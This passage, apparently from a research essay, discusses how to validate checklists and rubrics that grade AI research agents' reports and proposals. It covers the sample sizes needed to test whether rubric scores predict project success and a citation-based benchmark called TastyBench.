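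Liu and colleagues also tested whether their checklist undervalues agents that find things it doesn't mention. They had GPT-5 mini judge which of two agents had produced more useful findings, counting only those that matched no item on the list. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by checklist score. This supports using the checklist to compare agents, although GPT-5 mini had also applied the checklist, so its preferences may have influenced both rankings. A single report whose best finding isn't on the list could still be undervalued.

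### Validating a rubric

Most of the agreement figures above show whether a model applies a rubric as people do, not whether the rubric measures quality.

Researchers could first have experts rank the reports without seeing the rubric, then compare that ranking with the rubric's scores. They could also alter good reports and score them again. If the rubric is valid, a report's score should fall when they plant a serious error, such as a conclusion that contradicts the code, and should not rise when they add empty sections with the right headings.

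The strongest evidence that a rubric can grade proposals would be that its scores predict how the research turns out. Suppose a rubric picks the more successful of two projects 60% of the time. Distinguishing this from guessing would require about 200 pairs, or 400 completed projects. The proposals in TASTE are for projects of about four months, so even with only one researcher on each, the test would require more than 130 researcher-years. AI agents could perhaps do much of the work, but somebody would still have to judge which project in each pair was more successful.

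*TastyBench* measures a published paper's success by how quickly it gathers citations. This requires no expert judges, but it favours methods that other researchers can reuse. A study showing that a popular safety technique doesn't work might be more valuable than such a method and still score lower.
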